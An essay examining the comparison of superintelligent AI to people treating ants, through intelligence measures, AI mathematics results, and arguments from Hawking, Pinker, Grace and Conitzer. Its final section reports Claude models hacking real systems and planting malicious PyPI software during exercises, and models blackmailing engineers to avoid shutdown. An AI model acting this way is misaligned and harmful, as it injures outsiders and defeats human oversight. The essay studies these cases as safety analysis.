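Harris's slide also puts von Neumann some distance above "you and me". We can't use IQ scores to compare that distance with the gap between people and chickens, because they only compare people with one another. Someone with an IQ of 145 has done better than about 99.9 per cent of people, but isn't 45 per cent more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Giving an animal the same test wouldn't help. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) explains that the usual statistical methods estimate ability relative to the group tested, so two groups' results aren't properly comparable even when the questions are the same.

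Researchers can still compare raw scores on particular tasks. When Herrmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children, the chimpanzees did as well as the children on physical problems, which involved space, quantities and causes. The children did substantially better on social tasks, such as learning from a demonstration. If we count small children, the human range on the physical problems overlaps with that of other apes, and almost all of the difference between a chimpanzee and an adult on these problems must arise after the age of two.

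Another approach is to see how long machines take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best. In chess this was slow, taking 30 years from 1967, when a program won a tournament game against an amateur, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the world champion. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had thought that machines might cover this range quickly, because ordinary people and the best are so close on a scale that includes mice.

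Progress was much faster in mathematics. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that a few years ago people made fun of leading AI models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the best school students in the world. Sixteen months later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

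The difference between 30 years in chess and a few years in mathematics may partly reflect investment, because companies put far more money and computing power into AI in the 2020s than in the 1970s. It therefore doesn't show that the human range is wide in chess and narrow in mathematics. The practical point of Bostrom's scale has held up in mathematics, where a machine can now go from school level to the research frontier before most institutions have time to react. This progress is weaker evidence about von Neumann, who was also exceptional for the range of subjects in which he did original work.

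### Open problems in mathematics

djbinder recounts that in a few months, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which has no precedent in the history of science.

Many of the results came from OpenAI. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them on 6 October. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of these results as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The model failed on more than nine in ten of the problems, but nobody else had solved those either.

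Most of the model's 372 results were general proofs. Leech and colleagues found that only 78, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples of the kind a computer can find by brute force, searching through millions of cases for an exception to a general claim. Such a search takes speed but not much insight.

The model also didn't need an enormous amount of thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A mathematician thinking aloud at 150 words a minute would need two weeks to ten months of full-time work to get through that many. If each failed attempt used as many tokens as a successful one, the total including failures comes to the equivalent of five months to nine years per result. People have spent that long on a single problem, so although the model is much faster, speed alone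 doesn't explain why it succeeded where they had failed.

Kevin Kelly asked in 2017 what evidence there was that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Mathematics now provides plenty of evidence. djbinder calls the best AI systems "superhuman" at solving open problems, and a computer has checked every step of the Riemann proof. These results don't show how far above us the scale goes, or that machines have surpassed us in persuasion, strategy or running a company.

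They also don't show a gap like the one between a person and a chicken. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them to do new things, some of practical value. This is why he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026). His confidence fits David Deutsch's view that people can in principle understand whatever another mind discovers. But Aaronson said this would happen "if and when" mathematicians understood the ideas, and machines are producing proofs faster than people can study them.

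The results also challenge Landgrebe and Smith's claim that computers could never match even a crow at acting appropriately in new situations without training. An open problem is new in the sense that nobody knows the answer, though the models had trained on a great deal of other mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that algorithms ought to be good at proofs, while a crow has to cope with a world that keeps changing. That would preserve their definition of intelligence, but a machine could then make discoveries beyond the best human mathematicians and still not count as intelligent. Anyone worried about what machines can do would have little reason to define intelligence that way.

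### Questions that most people find easy

Four days after the Riemann proof, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people can answer. In one, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

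The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and gave credit for a family only when a model was right consistently. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8 per cent. Some of this fall is arithmetic, because a system that makes random mistakes on 3 per cent of questions will get four in a row right only 89 per cent of the time. People would lose marks under this rule too. Still, an office that wants to hand over a task completely needs to know how consistently the system gets it right.

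Vision accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with vision than with text. Some visual mistakes are consistent too. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit on it. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said no on all three attempts.

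Both tests make AI look weaker than it is if we treat them as samples of everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. Three leading models all missed Elorian's example.

But the tests do support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that AI has an uneven ability profile. The same generation of systems can solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades and can misjudge the space on a bookshelf. A scale with one point for each mind can't show this unevenness. The low end of the profile isn't very low, however. One system answered 97 per cent of these questions about ordinary tasks correctly, even though researchers had looked for questions that models fail.

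A general factor for AI systems wouldn't remove the unevenness. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 40 in vision. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor accounts for all the variation between the models, yet every model scores twice as high in mathematics as in vision. We should expect a large general factor anyway, because companies tend to improve many abilities at once when they build a bigger model. *General intelligence disentangled* points out that the general factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is.

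For the same reason, a test that indicates many abilities in people may not do so in machines. Language models can already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score goes with many other abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that this is a fact about one species. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes supplementing the usual rankings of AI models with a profile of each model. The profile would record, for example, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a confident user can talk it out of a correct answer. This would help people decide what to trust a model with, but it is still a proposal without results.

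### What researchers call intelligent

People who study minds and machines judge intelligence by more than performance. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience. Only 29 per cent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Asked to tick the things on a list that they considered intelligent, almost all ticked human adults, and more ticked cats and ants than ChatGPT and similar chatbots. Amoebas were the only living things on the list that got fewer ticks than the chatbots.

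The ticks show how many people think each thing is intelligent, not how intelligent it is. If everyone thought ants were slightly intelligent, while a third of people thought chatbots were brilliant and the rest thought they had no intelligence, ants would get more ticks. People gave these answers between November 2024 and January 2025, before the Olympiad results and long before the Riemann proof.

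The survey is more useful as evidence of what the researchers mean by "intelligence". More than 80 per cent included generalisation, adaptability and reasoning in it, and more than half thought that the systems of the time lacked each of these. About 56 per cent of students considered the systems intelligent, while about 77 per cent of senior researchers did not. One respondent objected to ranking people and other beings by intelligence, because of the idea's history in eugenics and racism. Sixty-two per cent of the researchers thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

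## Whether a more capable AI would treat people as people treat ants

Even if machines come to outdo people at everything, how they would treat us remains an open question. Harris answered by comparing people to ants, which builders kill without hating them. The comparison illustrates harm through indifference, where an agent bears its victims no ill will but has goals that conflict with their interests.

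An AI would treat people as people treat ants only if three conditions held: it was far more powerful than we are, its goals conflicted with our interests, and it cared too little about us to change its plans. The building site example makes the difference in power and the conflict easy to see, since ants can't stop an excavator, and a colony and a foundation can't occupy the same ground. But the comparison assumes the lack of concern, which listeners supply themselves because they know how little most people care about ants.

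A lack of concern doesn't follow from a gap in power. In Britain, a builder who finds bats roosting in a roof needs a licence to disturb them, though bats are as helpless against builders as ants are. Newborn babies are helpless too, and their need for care at night conflicts with their parents' need for sleep, yet most parents look after them. So Harris's comparison gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to treat us the way we treat ants rather than the way we treat bats or babies.

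### From an anthill to a skyscraper

The physicist Stephen Hawking used ants to make the same point eight months before Harris did. In October 2015 he answered questions from Reddit users, including an AI teacher who complained that every class ended up in "The Terminator Conversation" about evil machines. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". The project's goal is good, since it produces green energy, but the ants drown because that goal doesn't include protecting them. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted the answers for the Future of Life Institute. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, tells almost the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a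 Robot Takeover*.

In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Émile Torres (2017) used the comparison against Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*. Shermer had argued in the magazine that an "evil" AI would need traits such as vengefulness and acquisitiveness, which no programmer would bother to include. He also quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI without feelings can't want anything. Torres returned to the ant colonies of the Motherboard article, which people destroy without hating the ants. Torres also borrowed an example from the researcher Olle Häggström, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target. The missile example refutes Chorost's point, at least if "wanting" means steering towards a result and correcting course when something gets in the way.

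Torres was less convincing on how closely a machine's values must match ours. Torres wrote that getting them 90 per cent right may not be enough, just as dialling nine digits out of ten correctly doesn't reach someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. But two people who agree on nine moral questions out of ten can usually live next door to each other. The danger depends on which values are missing. A machine with no objection to killing us would be a catastrophe even if it shared all our tastes in art, but one that valued our lives would not be one just because it disliked our music.

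In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who build a skyscraper on top of an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport objected that Yudkowsky had never explained how anyone would build a superintelligent machine. He compared Yudkowsky to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. A safety researcher replied under the post that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning the dinosaur, and some founders of the field warned that it might kill everyone, people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

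Newport was right that the comparison assumes the gap in power, but his evidence that the gap is far off is now badly out of date. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything more advanced than basic demonstrations. Within a year, Claude models were working alone for 10 to 34 hours at a time and breaking into real companies' systems.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

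Shermer had drawn on Steven Pinker, who thinks people worried about AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker defines intelligence much as Torres does and adds that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that humans want to dominate their rivals and amass resources because humans evolved through natural selection, a competitive process, and that engineers need not give an intelligent machine the same desires.

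Pinker's point is a good answer to anyone who expects an AI to crave power for its own sake, but it doesn't answer the ant comparison, because the builder has no wish to dominate ants either. Hawking accepted most of a similar argument that a biologist put to him on Reddit, agreeing that an AI designed by people could have any goals. But he followed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in expecting a very intelligent AI to seek survival and resources as steps towards whatever goal it has. A machine that is trying to cure cancer can't finish if somebody switches it off, and it will finish sooner with more laboratories. How strong this pressure is depends on the goal. A machine whose only goal is to tidy a spreadsheet by this evening would gain little from acquiring more resources.

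Pinker also rejects this version, calling such scenarios "self-refuting". He argues that they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request.

The second complaint conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something. If those are different, then understanding what people want is also different from wanting to give it to them. A con artist, for example, understands what his victims want. The danger is that training might have given a superintelligence some other goal, which it would know we disapproved of, not that it would misread an instruction.

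His first complaint has more force. He points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from each accident. AI companies can learn in the same way as long as people can still correct the machine after an accident. Harris worried that there might be only one chance to get it right. If so, a good record with smaller accidents would help engineers prepare but wouldn't show that they were ready.

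### Why people don't trade with ants

A powerful AI with different goals might still leave us alone if we were useful to it. A common retort is that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, took the retort literally and asked why we don't.

Grace thinks the ants would be worth hiring. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. She raises the daily wage to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. To estimate how much they could remove in a day, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes about three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, which works out to about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clear them up every day for $5.

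Grace puts the rate for human cleaners at $35 an hour. At that rate, $5 buys less than nine minutes of sweeping, so the ants are cheaper only if the job would take a person longer than that. But she chose a job at which ants have little advantage. They would be worth much more for work inside pipes, on the outsides of tall buildings or in cracks that need glue. People could also give them a plate of honey in exchange for leaving the kitchen when asked.

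Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants which jobs they want done or that they would pay for them, and an ant may be unable to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI can talk to us. It might have thoughts we could never follow, but we could bargain with it without sharing them all. Even with ants, being able to say "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a bargain.

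Communication makes trade possible but not likely. People communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, yet own them rather than pay them. When a dog stars in a film, its owner keeps the money. If a breed doesn't suit us, we breed a different one. A defender of Grace could say that dogs understand too little to negotiate, and that owners would gladly offer a dog a deal to stop it eating something harmful if they could. But people have also enslaved other people, who could talk, make promises and do valuable work, because they had the power to take that work without paying a fair price and cared too little about the workers to refrain.

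The other difficulty is that we may eventually have nothing to offer AI in trade. Grace accepts that people will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things that we can't. Economists argue that trade can benefit both sides even then. If a machine is a thousand times better than a person at research and only ten times better at gardening, it gains by doing the research and leaving the gardening to the person. This works as long as supporting the person takes up nothing the machine could use. But if the land and energy that support one gardener could instead run a machine that does ten times as much gardening, an AI that could take the land would gain more by taking it than by trading. Farmers stopped keeping most of their horses after tractors arrived, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

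We could try to bargain early, while AI still depends on us, and ask for a guaranteed share of what it produces later. But we would need to know whether it would keep the bargain once it no longer had to. Grace's argument is most reassuring about a period when AI is powerful but still needs us, and she expects that our usefulness might last for a while. After that, our safety would depend on whether AI cared about us, or on whether we had kept the power to enforce the deal.

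### If ants had designed us

The largest difference between our position and the ants' is that ants had no part in making us. People are making AI, so they have some chance to decide what it cares about. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, imagines that ants had the same chance with us. He doesn't explain how they could have shaped what we care about, but assumes they succeeded and asks what life would then be like for them.

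He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, people build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease and can't stop an epidemic when one comes. In the second, the ants have made people take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters, so people farm anteaters across much of the land and release them next to the colonies to spear them. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them.

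The next memoirs add restrictions that would prevent such farms. If people may only give the ants information, they can point out food and predators but can't explain infection. If they may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but can't use a fungicide. In the sixth memoir, people may do anything except alter the anthills. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, which stay on Earth and never learn what a planet is. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light.

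Conitzer finds none of these outcomes completely satisfactory, even though the humans in all of them do what the ants created them to do. But the outcomes are very different from Harris's building site. The ants in the sixth memoir are probably the safest animals in the universe, and Conitzer allows that some people might settle for a similar arrangement. The frightening case is the anteater farms, where the humans care intensely about something close to the ants' welfare, but the ants would be better off without those humans.

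How far this applies to us depends on how much we could understand. A patient who knows nothing about fungi can still agree to take a fungicide once a doctor has explained what it does. If David Deutsch is right that people can understand any explanation, a superintelligence could tell us about the farms before it built them, provided it was honest and gave us time. Conitzer doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this. He suggests that quantum physics may already be near our limits, since a century of work has brought us little closer to grasping it intuitively. Physicists have nevertheless used it to build lasers and computer chips, so people can make good decisions about things they find very strange.

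Geoffrey Hinton wants engineers to work directly on making AI care about people. In August 2025 he proposed giving it "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people rather than gain power over them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton returned to the idea at a New York conference in May 2026, where he said that companies could still make AIs that care about us, but that "nobody's putting much effort into that." Hinton also gave a reason to doubt Pinker's contrast between design and evolution. Competition between bands of our ancestors made people loyal to their own group and cruel to others, and he expects competition between companies to produce AIs that aren't nice to us. Companies, unlike evolution, have to please customers, but a customer may well prefer an AI that gets the job done even when that harms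 strangers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that companies are making only "interactive fiction" that predicts what real beings would write, not beings themselves. That distinction matters a great deal to whether an AI can feel love, but less to whether it is safe. Just as a missile can destroy a target without hatred, a machine could protect people without affection if its training reliably made it do so.

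### How current models behave

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online.

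In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 wanted an email account, but signing up for one required a phone number. It tried to find some cryptocurrency to buy the number with and couldn't, so it turned to a free disposable address instead and used that to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their tools. Fifteen systems installed the software, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, and they were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to the convenient answer.

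Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The models were reckless "in the narrow pursuit of a task", and outsiders suffered because they were in the way. That is close to what Harris described. But the models weren't wholly indifferent, whereas a builder would keep digging even after learning for certain that the ants were real and had never agreed to the building. An internal research model broke off its attack when it realised that its target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode. Mythos 5 stopped in reruns only when the evidence became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed this was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

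Other work suggests that training can make models more considerate. In earlier tests, models could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on those tests.

In the full study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the test. Misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the figure fell to 3 per cent. They then tried training that was much less like the test, in which the model learned to give thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own. This cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero with a small fraction of the data and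 improved its results on a broader check of its conduct.

Values can carry over from one kind of situation to another, especially when training teaches the reasons for them. Hinton exaggerates when he says that nobody is putting much effort into this. But later models still broke into real systems, even though Anthropic had used these methods on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5. The blackmail test hadn't shown how they would behave in a hacking exercise that they believed, or wanted to believe, was fake.

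The incidents and the training study don't show how a superintelligence would behave. Engineers may be able to fix the recklessness of today's models. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The training study's good results may not last either. The training relied on examples that people, or models following principles people wrote, could recognise as good, and perhaps nobody could do that for plans as far beyond us as anteater farms are beyond ants. Kutasov and colleagues themselves call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

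The current evidence also comes from models that people can still switch off and retrain. To find out how an AI treats people who have no power over it, researchers would have to give up that power or make the AI believe they had. Giving it up would create the danger they want to avoid. Deceiving the AI is getting harder, because models look for signs that a test is fake, and in the recreated incident every model that did severe harm had first decided that some part of the situation wasn't real.
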